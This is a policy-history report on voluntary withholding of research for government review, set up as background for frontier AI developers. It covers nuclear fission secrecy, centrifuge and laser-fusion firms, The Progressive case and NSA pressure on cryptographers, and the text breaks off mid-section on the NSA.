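# When private developers have paused or delayed work for government review

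## What counts as pausing for government review?

Scientists and companies sometimes hold back a paper, an experiment or a product so that a government can examine it first. Most known cases concern dual-use work, which is research or technology that has peaceful uses but can also cause serious harm. They range from nuclear fission in 1939, through cryptography, genetic engineering and virology, to the AI models of 2026. In many of these cases, officials had some legal power over the work but asked for a pause or delay instead of using it. Frontier AI developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Whether such requests would also work with them depends on why earlier developers agreed and which of those developers really had a choice.

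Voluntary withholding means holding back work when no law or order in force at the time requires the developer to do so. Government review means examination of the work by a state body, or by a panel it set up, before publication, use or release. A pause for government review is voluntary withholding in which the developer waits at least partly so that such a review can happen. Withholding still counts as voluntary if the developer resents it or gives in to informal pressure, as when a physicist angrily agrees to wait after a general's third phone call.

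A pause can be a prepublication review, in which an author submits a manuscript to a reviewing body before publishing it, or a moratorium, in which people in a field agree to halt a whole class of work for a time. For AI models, it can also be pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its release, or staged release, in which selected users get the model before the public does.

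### Orders, private reasons and licences

A developer who obeys a binding order is not pausing voluntarily. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest public model. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's compliance is evidence of the force of export law, but poor evidence of whether it would have waited if merely asked. A single episode can start with a request and end with an order, so it matters whether the developer paused before or after the order.

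Delays for the developer's own reasons are harder to distinguish from pauses for government review. Companies often postpone products because of faults or because a rival has just launched something better. Officials may look at the work during such a delay without having caused it. The useful test is whether the developer would have released the product sooner if nobody in government had taken an interest. Outsiders can seldom answer that with much confidence, and companies have a motive to present a late release as a responsible choice. Written records from the time therefore deserve more weight than later accounts.

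Ordinary licensing also involves waiting, but under a standing rule that applies to everyone in the same position. For example, an American inventor who wants to apply for a patent abroad may first need a licence from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The USPTO expected about 6,900 petitions a year for expedited licences from people with no matching American application (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025). These inventors are waiting for a government to examine their work, but they were not singled out and did not volunteer to wait.

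### A request with a power behind it

Suppose a small firm finds a way to spot submerged submarines in commercial satellite pictures. It plans to publish the method in March and start selling the software abroad in April. In February, a Defense Department official calls and asks the firm to hold the paper for sixty days while naval experts read it. No statute requires the firm to agree. But the official also mentions that the Commerce Department could write to the firm and require a licence for its foreign sales, and the firm holds the paper.

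The firm's sixty-day wait counts as voluntary withholding because no order was in force. But the firm faced a fair chance of losing its foreign customers if it refused, and it might have refused without that threat. The Commerce Department's unused authority is a reserve power, meaning a legal power the government could use if a developer refused its request. Many of the historical cases similarly fall between free choice and compulsion.

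Small changes to the story move it along that range. If the Commerce letter arrives on day twenty, the firm is obeying an order on foreign transfers from then on. If the software would not have been ready before June anyway, the request added little delay, and the firm itself caused most of it. If the official had no power to cite, the firm's willingness to wait would be better evidence of goodwill, or perhaps of hope for a Navy contract.

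A reserve power can also be weaker than it sounds. A licence requirement on foreign sales might not stop publication of the paper, because American export rules exempt much published material. The firm and the official may not know about this exemption.

### The legal tools

Four American powers come up repeatedly as ones the government could use but holds in reserve. One applies to a developer because of the subject of the work, another because of a patent application, a third because the recipient is foreign, and a fourth because of federal money.

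Restricted Data is the category defined by subject. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the act carried the wartime bomb project's controls into peacetime. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that officials have removed from it. Because the definition begins with "all data", lawyers and officials have often read it to mean that such information is "born classified", or secret from its creation, whoever creates it. According to the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data*, the government has tested its authority to block publication on this basis in court only once, and the result was inconclusive.

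Under the federal rules on *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that new information within the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the Energy Department's classification director decides. They presume that basic science is unclassified. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private persons generated without a government contract, and they must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision publicly, but it need not give details. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. A person who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way faces up to ten years.

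A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows an application for a private invention to the defence agencies if the Commissioner thinks publication might harm national security. If the head of one of those agencies concludes that it would, the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and every claim against the government over the invention, and can also be fined or imprisoned.

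In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations sharply criticized this system. It found that an agency head's opinion was in effect final, and that inventors had filed only 29 administrative claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders. The committee also identified the system's main gap, which is that it doesn't reach developers who never apply for a patent. Private inventors could publish without patent protection, or seek a patent and risk an order.

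Most secrecy orders apply to work that the government made or paid for. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's compilation of patent office figures, lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. None of the 356 new orders that year applied to a private inventor, compared with 25 the year before.

Export controls restrict what a developer can transfer to foreign recipients. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence before a company sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. It can also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An export-control directive is an order forbidding transfer to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence. The bureau can issue one to a single company through an "is informed" letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*,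 in the Harvard Law Review, explains that such a letter confidentially notifies the company that it now needs a licence. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) says these letters have been used fairly regularly against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They are well suited to being held in reserve because an official can send one quickly to a single firm without writing a general rule.

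University research is mostly exempt from these controls because the fundamental research exclusion covers results that researchers intend, and are free, to publish. According to Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a project qualifies only if the researchers have not agreed to let a sponsor or the government approve publication. UT Austin's *Export Control University Exceptions* allows limited sponsor reviews to protect patents and proprietary information, but not broader restrictions. Under the export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), once a researcher or company decides to keep research results restricted, technology of a kind the rules cover becomes subject to them. A scientist who agrees to let officials vet a paper may therefore lose the legal status that made it free to publish, which is a reason to refuse even for someone who is not hostile to government.

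Conditions on research grants bind only those who take government funds, and only while they take them. The newest American example is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. The law firm Butler Snow, in *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, adds that funded institutions must also accept wider review, certification and monitoring. The policy carries out an executive order of May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, violators can lose their funding immediately and their eligibility for life-science grants for up to five years. Such a loss may come close to shutting down a university laboratory, so even a friendly request from a funding agency is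 hard for a laboratory to refuse, though a company that relies on private investment can ignore it.

The US Supreme Court, however, applies a "heavy presumption" against prior restraint, a government or court order that forbids publication in advance. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, traces the doctrine through the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing classified material on the Vietnam War. The presumption is not absolute, and in 1931 the Court had accepted that a government might block publication of the sailing dates of troopships. Because the presumption protects speech, it offers a scientist who wants to publish a paper more protection than it offers a company that wants to ship a machine.

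Courts have not settled how the presumption applies to technical secrets created by private inventors. Nestor doubts that courts that let newspapers print the government's own secrets would readily uphold a ban on publishing a private inventor's secrets, but concedes that some inventions would be dangerous enough to justify one. Cases rarely get far enough for a court to decide the question. When the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles challenged their secrecy order on free-speech grounds, the court declined to rule because the government had already lifted the order. While an order is in force, the inventor can also hardly describe the invention in open court.

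This legal uncertainty gives both sides a reason to prefer a request to an order. Officials avoid the risk that a judge will strike down their power, and the developer avoids an expensive lawsuit over a right it may not have. A developer's agreement to pause can therefore reflect its guess about how a court would rule as much as its view of the danger.

### Five questions for each case

Episodes from such different fields are comparable only if the same questions go to each.

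1. Who asked? A colleague's plea and a call from an agency with power to act are different things, even in identical words. Sometimes the developer asks. One inventor of a uranium-enrichment process requested a secrecy order on his own patent application, and sued when the government declined to impose one.
2. What did the developer withhold, and for how long? Holding back a few technical details while announcing the result is a smaller concession than silence. The length of a delay should run from the date when the developer would otherwise have gone ahead, which is often a matter of estimate.
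3. What power stood in reserve? It matters whether the power covered this work, whether the developer knew of it, and whether officials would plausibly have used it.
4. What ended the delay? The reviewers may have cleared the work, or a rival may have published first, or the developer may have lost patience. A pause that ends in approval is better evidence for the arrangement than one that collapses.
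5. What did the delay achieve? A developer can comply perfectly and protect nobody, if the dangerous knowledge was already abroad or the government did nothing with the time. This is usually the hardest question, because the answer requires a judgement about what would have happened without the wait.

### What the record leaves out

The surviving cases are a biased sample of requests. The public record probably understates how often withholding succeeds, because secrecy hides cases in which developers stayed silent and the information stayed secret. Patent examiners use a list of technologies to help identify sensitive applications, and Nestor found that the last readable version dates from 1971; later releases are almost wholly blacked out. The Federation of American Scientists, which has tracked secrecy orders for years, concluded that the real scope of the system is not publicly known.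 Some inventors' lawsuits may still be under seal, and the government does not publish its "is informed" letters. Even when nuclear information leaks, people with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm that it is accurate or classified.

The record probably overstates how often developers agree to government requests. When a company quietly turns an official down, neither has much reason to record it. The official has failed, and the company gains little by advertising that it refused a national security request, whereas cooperation makes good publicity.

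There is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel out. The patent office's annual totals cannot correct them, because they count only orders and omit requests that a developer accepts over the telephone. Historians can usually reconstruct in detail only the episodes that produced a lawsuit, a congressional inquiry or a public quarrel among scientists. These episodes can show how a pause worked and what pressures the parties felt, but dividing the known agreements by the known requests would not give a reliable rate of compliance.

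## Why did nuclear scientists and companies hold back their work?

Historians know the nuclear fission case unusually well because the physicists kept their letters and cables, and several later gave interviews. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses this material to reconstruct two attempts at voluntary secrecy. The two plans were much alike, but the first collapsed in April 1939, while the second took hold in the summer of 1940. Government officials had little to do with either. They became more involved after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them a disputed claim over nuclear information that private scientists and companies produced on their own.

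### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. German chemists discovered this process, fission, in December 1938. If each split also releases enough new neutrons, these can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee physicist, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented his ideas in Britain and persuaded the government there to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he had also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, but leading British physicists were unenthusiastic.

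In January 1939 Szilard made the same case in New York to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. He warned that bombs might be possible and that physicists might have to stop publishing, and he said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 16 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

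The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on the day the French note appeared, a day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. They left the decision to George Pegram, a respected senior physicist at Columbia.

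While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends built a broad coalition. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, signed a cable to Paris on 31 March that set out the plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed to take part, although he doubted secrecy was possible. A competing group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed, and Szilard's friends brought in John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*.

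Joliot refused. His group first cabled that the proposal was reasonable but "comes too late", and on 7 April he made the final decision to publish. His colleagues later recalled several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The group worried that if others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected well before any bomb. They also thought that privately circulated papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Finally, they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American would have been more persuasive.

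A journalist's mistake made things worse. In February, the American news agency Science Service had reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium, and in March it described the French result as confirming that work. The Washington group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. But the French concluded that the Americans were already publishing and getting the credit.

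Joliot's refusal ended the plan, although most of the other groups had been willing to wait. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print after a delay of a few weeks. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

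### The Reference Committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the federal government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, since they had not yet made their names. The committee did nothing, and at its meeting on 27 April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

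Meanwhile Szilard asked individual scientists not to publish. He held back his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and found that it absorbed few enough to serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but complied when Pegram made the same request.

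The carbon figure may have been the most valuable result anyone withheld. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. The American figure would have contradicted their conclusion. Weart thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can know.

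To make the withholding systematic, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. He made the proposal in April 1940 at a meeting of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences that brought American scientists together to advise the government. The Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's official history of the bomb project, reports that the council then set up a Reference Committee under Luther Eisenhart to cover every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

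An editor who was unsure whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually posted copies to the other subcommittee members, gathered their opinions and told the editor the result. The subcommittee approved harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

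Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the wider committee, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. Neither Weart nor the Smyth Report counts the papers that editors referred or the committee withheld. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) gives the nearest figure. It describes Tate's March 1946 list of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that authors had voluntarily withheld from the *Physical Review*. That is a minimum, because the list covers one journal and omits anything that physicists never submitted.

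Strictly speaking, the reviewers were a scientific academy's panel and not a state body. But the uranium subcommittee included a government official, Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee. Weart therefore slightly overstates the case when he says that physicists ran the procedure with no government participation.

### Turner's letter and the plutonium papers

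In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner argued that in a reactor it would change, through several steps, into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. He had unknowingly described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, and he implied that there was an official effort to withhold such work, although the government had just declined to organise one. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication. He may have believed that he was cooperating with the authorities rather than with Szilard alone.

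A few weeks later, on 15 June, the same journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting that they had made neptunium, the first step in Turner's sequence. They had not noticed the connection with fission, so they did not think to hold the letter back. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. The episode strengthened the case for Breit's committee, because private appeals could reach only those who already knew their work was sensitive, and a specialist panel could spot dangers that authors had missed.

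The papers that announced plutonium followed the new procedure. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues sent the *Physical Review* evidence that they had probably made element 94, and in March Seaborg's group sent confirmation. The journal did not publish either letter until April 1946. By then the Smyth Report had discussed plutonium in some detail.

Before printing the papers, Tate wrote to Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, who agreed that further delay served no purpose but advised him to check first because of public alarm about spies. Tate then asked Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that such papers belonged to their authors and that no law required anyone to consult the government. He added that a prudent editor would still seek advice, since an article might conceivably breach the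 Espionage Act. Despite the long wait, Seaborg and McMillan still received credit for their discoveries and shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### Why the second attempt worked

Better procedures do not explain the difference, because the 1939 plan already let authors register their priority with a journal and share manuscripts privately. It also had the support of Tate, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

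The war made American scientists more willing to hold back their work. A history by NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, says that control of American journals became effective only after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in the spring of 1940. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects "essentially on a war basis". The war had also removed much of the competition. In 1939 each group feared that another would publish first, but by mid-1940 the French, British and German groups had all gone quiet, so an American who waited had far less to lose.

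Breit also had more standing than Szilard because he wrote to editors as the chairman of a subcommittee in an established scientific institution. He was largely acting on his own initiative, but few editors would have known that. Similarly, Fermi rejected Szilard's request about carbon but accepted Pegram's.

The danger had also become more believable. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (*Nuclear Fission*, 1986) found that physicists in 1939 thought a weapon was too far off to consider carefully and expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did. But by May 1940, the carbon measurements suggested that a reactor would probably work.

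These changes happened at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each one mattered. The war was probably the most important, because it changed both how the physicists viewed secrecy and what they lost by keeping their work secret.

### Did the silence alert Soviet physicists?

A well-known objection to withholding fission research is that the missing papers alerted the Soviet Union to the American work. In its 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations repeated an account of this by the historian David Holloway. Early in 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through American and British journals and found nothing on fission. Fermi, Szilard and other familiar names no longer appeared. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build a uranium bomb without delay. In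 October 1942, Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet bomb project.

Flyorov noticed the silence and used it as an argument, but the Reference Committee caused only part of it. According to the Smyth Report, so many physicists had moved into war work that editors had almost no papers left to refer to the committee. Most of the missing names would have disappeared from the journals anyway. The censorship was also public knowledge during the war, when TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications.

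Soviet physicists knew that fission mattered before they noticed the silence. Flyorov had co-discovered a form of it, and by early 1940 Soviet groups had worked out that a reactor could run if they found a suitable moderator. Weart thinks the French publication of April 1939 may have helped start Soviet nuclear research, which would mean that published work alerted Soviet scientists three years before the silence did. The order of events also does not show that Flyorov's letter persuaded Stalin.

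Flyorov inferred from the gap in the journals that the Americans took the subject seriously. By not publishing, the physicists gave away this hint but kept the more useful information that carbon would work as a moderator, a possibility that Soviet scientists, like the Germans, had at first failed to consider seriously.

### A book about the bomb

In the autumn of 1945, nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show that atomic secrecy was futile. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes how their plan went wrong. The nine had worked on radar during the war, not on the bomb, so they had no legal duty to keep its secrets. They gave seminars on reactors and bombs, using prewar papers and the Smyth Report, and in early 1946 they submitted the results as a book to the publisher McGraw-Hill. One chapter described implosion, in which the bomb's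 core is squeezed evenly from all sides until it is dense enough to explode. The nine did not know that the Nagasaki bomb had used this method, or that officials treated even the word "implosion" as secret.

McGraw-Hill's reviewers warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of the book classified. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship, but then agreed to send the department a copy. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, urged the department not to comment on private work. He also pointed out that asking for specific deletions would reveal which guesses were right.

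General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, nevertheless insisted that the section on bomb design be cut. In July 1946 one of his officials offered the authors a choice. The War Department would send a letter clearing the book if they cut the section, or tell their publisher that it objected if they kept it. The official appealed to national security in general. He could not rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman did not sign until August and which took effect in January 1947.

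The authors agreed to the cut, provided Groves personally stated in writing that they were under no suspicion. The department sent its approval, but Groves declined to write the letter. In 1947 the matter passed to the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Army. The AEC wanted to recover the 30 or 40 copies of the draft already in circulation, and an FBI agent asked the group's leader, William Stephens, to list the recipients from memory. In February 1948 the AEC said it could not approve the book as it stood, because the text did not fully match the 1946 agreement.

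The book appeared in late 1948 without the section on bomb design. By then it was out of date, and it apparently attracted no reviews. That year, at a security clearance hearing, the AEC counted work on the book against one of the former graduate students. The authors had given up their most striking evidence and more than two years for an approval that the next agency did not fully honour. The delay probably protected very little, since the Soviet Union had mastered implosion by the time the AEC declassified it in 1951. Wellerstein suggests that the authors might have faced no sanction if they had published without asking.

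The AEC made a similar request in 1950, when *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The editors thought physicists everywhere already knew its technical content, but they reluctantly made the requested cuts. The AEC supervised the destruction of the original copies and printing plates. But Bethe was an AEC consultant, so the article was not purely private work.

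### Private centrifuge research

For companies, the requests could threaten a whole business. In 1960, several American firms began to explore gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate uranium-235, the form that can fuel a bomb. AEC studies of the period warned that a country could build a secret centrifuge plant without much difficulty, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The State Department sought an agreement with allies to classify the technology. Leaks from those talks helped produce a front-page *New York Times* story in October 1960. This and other press reports made the centrifuge better known around the world, according to the National Security Archive.

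At home, the AEC relied on the words "all data" in the definition of Restricted Data. It already issued access permits, which let companies see government secrets if they followed security rules. In April 1961 it extended the permits to centrifuge work, whether or not a company wanted to see government data, so firms in effect needed a permit to have access to their own research. The staff had originally proposed that companies hand over all their technical data and license their inventions to the government in return for royalties.

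The AEC's lawyers knew that this claim could be challenged. According to the House committee's history of the policy, a Justice Department lawyer said in 1965 that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the act covered private data. The AEC spent years drafting a separate rule for such data but never issued it. Instead, it used "no-fund contracts", under which a company accepted the government's security terms and received no money.

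Four companies moved from permits to government contracts and continued their centrifuge research. In March 1967 the government decided that stopping private centrifuge work would best serve national security. According to a law review article reprinted by the House committee, the companies lost the use of their own findings. The article mentions no compensation. The loss was catastrophic for one company because centrifuges were its entire business. The companies had first accepted supervision in return for permission to continue, but by 1967 they were government contractors and it was much harder for them to refuse.

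The same article found no case in which the government had sued or prosecuted a company to enforce these controls, because companies had almost always accepted them. It suggests that a typical firm contacted the government first, to check its results or find out whether it could patent them. When officials replied that the work was Restricted Data, the firm underestimated the cost of the controls and accepted them because that was easiest.

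### KMS and laser fusion

Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had also worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was a consultant to KMS Industries, a Michigan company. In the late 1960s he calculated that powerful lasers could compress a tiny sphere of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fused and released energy. KMS hoped to build small power reactors on this principle. The AEC worried that the research might also help people design hydrogen bombs.

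In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner recalled that AEC officials told him in 1969 that his work was classified and that he had to stop. He and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, took their case to the commission, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, decided to let the company go ahead. Brueckner estimated that the delay lasted a few months and thought the AEC had been firm but fair. He was speaking nearly forty years later, and Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

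KMS kept its project and applied for patents, but it had to work under AEC secrecy rules. In 1972, scientists at a government laboratory published ideas about laser compression that Brueckner believed secrecy had prevented him from publishing. In May 1974 the company announced that it had produced what it believed were fusion neutrons (*KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion*, Physics Today, 1974). KMS never built the reactors. Technical problems set it back far more than the AEC did, as Brueckner said the early calculations had underestimated the laser energy needed by a factor of about a thousand.

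It is not clear why the AEC let KMS continue after it had stopped the centrifuge companies. One likely reason is that a working centrifuge could have given another country bomb material fairly soon, whereas laser fusion was still mostly calculations. KMS could also appeal directly to the commissioners, and it had a scientist they knew.

### The Progressive refuses

In the 1970s, several students designed nuclear weapons from published sources to show that governments needed to guard bomb materials better. According to Wellerstein, all of them agreed to censor themselves, but Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, did not. Morland had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works through his own research, and the magazine wanted to print his account to show that the government's secrecy was futile.

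The Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's powers over nuclear information, received the article in late February 1979. A professor had forwarded a draft on his own initiative, and the editors then asked the department to check the article's accuracy. On 1 March the department asked them not to publish. It said that about a fifth of the text was Restricted Data and offered to rewrite those passages. The magazine refused.

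The government then sued under the Atomic Energy Act's ban on disclosing Restricted Data. It obtained a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime, one of the few accepted grounds for prior restraint.

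The restraint lasted just over six months. On 27 August Charles Hansen, a California programmer, sent several newspapers and members of Congress a letter containing much the same information. The government won an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley on 15 September, but the next day a Wisconsin newspaper not covered by the order printed the letter. On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would drop its case because the information was now public.

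The government's case had already been weakening. After the injunction, the magazine discovered that a public library at Los Alamos had held a document with the hydrogen bomb information for more than four years. The government said the document was there by mistake. Wellerstein says the appeal judges, who heard arguments on 13 September, seemed sceptical that material worked out from public sources could be secret. They never ruled, so the government avoided a decision that might have gone against it.

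In a settlement a year later, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone over the case. The magazine and its co-defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000, and Judge Warren left his orders on the record. In June 1980 the Department of Energy told Congress that it had gotten the courts to enforce the act. The next author or company to receive such a request could therefore expect to spend months in court and a considerable amount of money before winning the freedom to publish.

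## Why did cryptographers submit their work to the National Security Agency?

Congress never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects the American government's own. It persuaded academics to send it papers before publication, and several large companies to keep work secret or change a product. The academics gave up little by agreeing, and they hoped to avoid a compulsory system. The companies had business with the government to protect.

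The dispute began because academics had started doing work that governments had long kept to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over an open line. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), the agency regarded this technique as classified. The agency accepted that the two men had worked it out without classified material.

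### A letter about arms exports

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and would soon hold a symposium where Hellman's group was to speak. Meyer warned that articles on cryptography might break weapons export rules, and that the institute and its authors could be prosecuted. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The researchers could not have known that in 1977, so they had to treat the letter as a possible official threat.

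Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking NSA staff which topics to stay away from, but they would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who found nothing in the rules on classified information or atomic energy that prevented publication. Arms export law was the only likely obstacle. A court might count a public talk as an export, although a prosecution might fail on free-speech grounds. Schwartz told Hellman that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

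The symposium went ahead at Cornell University in October 1977. Schwartz had advised against letting Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Both wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented for them. The group withheld nothing, and the government took no action.

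### Secrecy orders and research grants

The patent system gave officials a firmer power, the secrecy order. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his device to anyone except federal agents. According to Wallerstein's history for the National Academies, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the patent office gave no reasons, set no end date and did not say whether Davida could appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell.

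Publicity was the only check on these secrecy orders that worked. The inventors protested, the press covered both cases widely, and within months the government lifted both orders, though no court had forced it to. It lifted Davida's in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found that no judge had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. It also found that agency heads had delegated their power to seek these orders to subordinates, so a fairly junior official could silence a professor.

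The government had even less power over researchers who did not apply for patents. President Carter's June 1978 executive order barred officials from classifying private research unless it drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Federal grants gave the government another way to influence academic cryptographers, because most of them needed money.

In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science. An NSF official agreed to send the agency cryptography proposals for review, but said the foundation would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. By then the NSA had already approved a grant application from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA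 complains in its own history that the application's wording was too general for its reviewers to notice the threat.

The NSA was more alert in the summer of 1980, when Rivest and Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, applied for new grants. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified.

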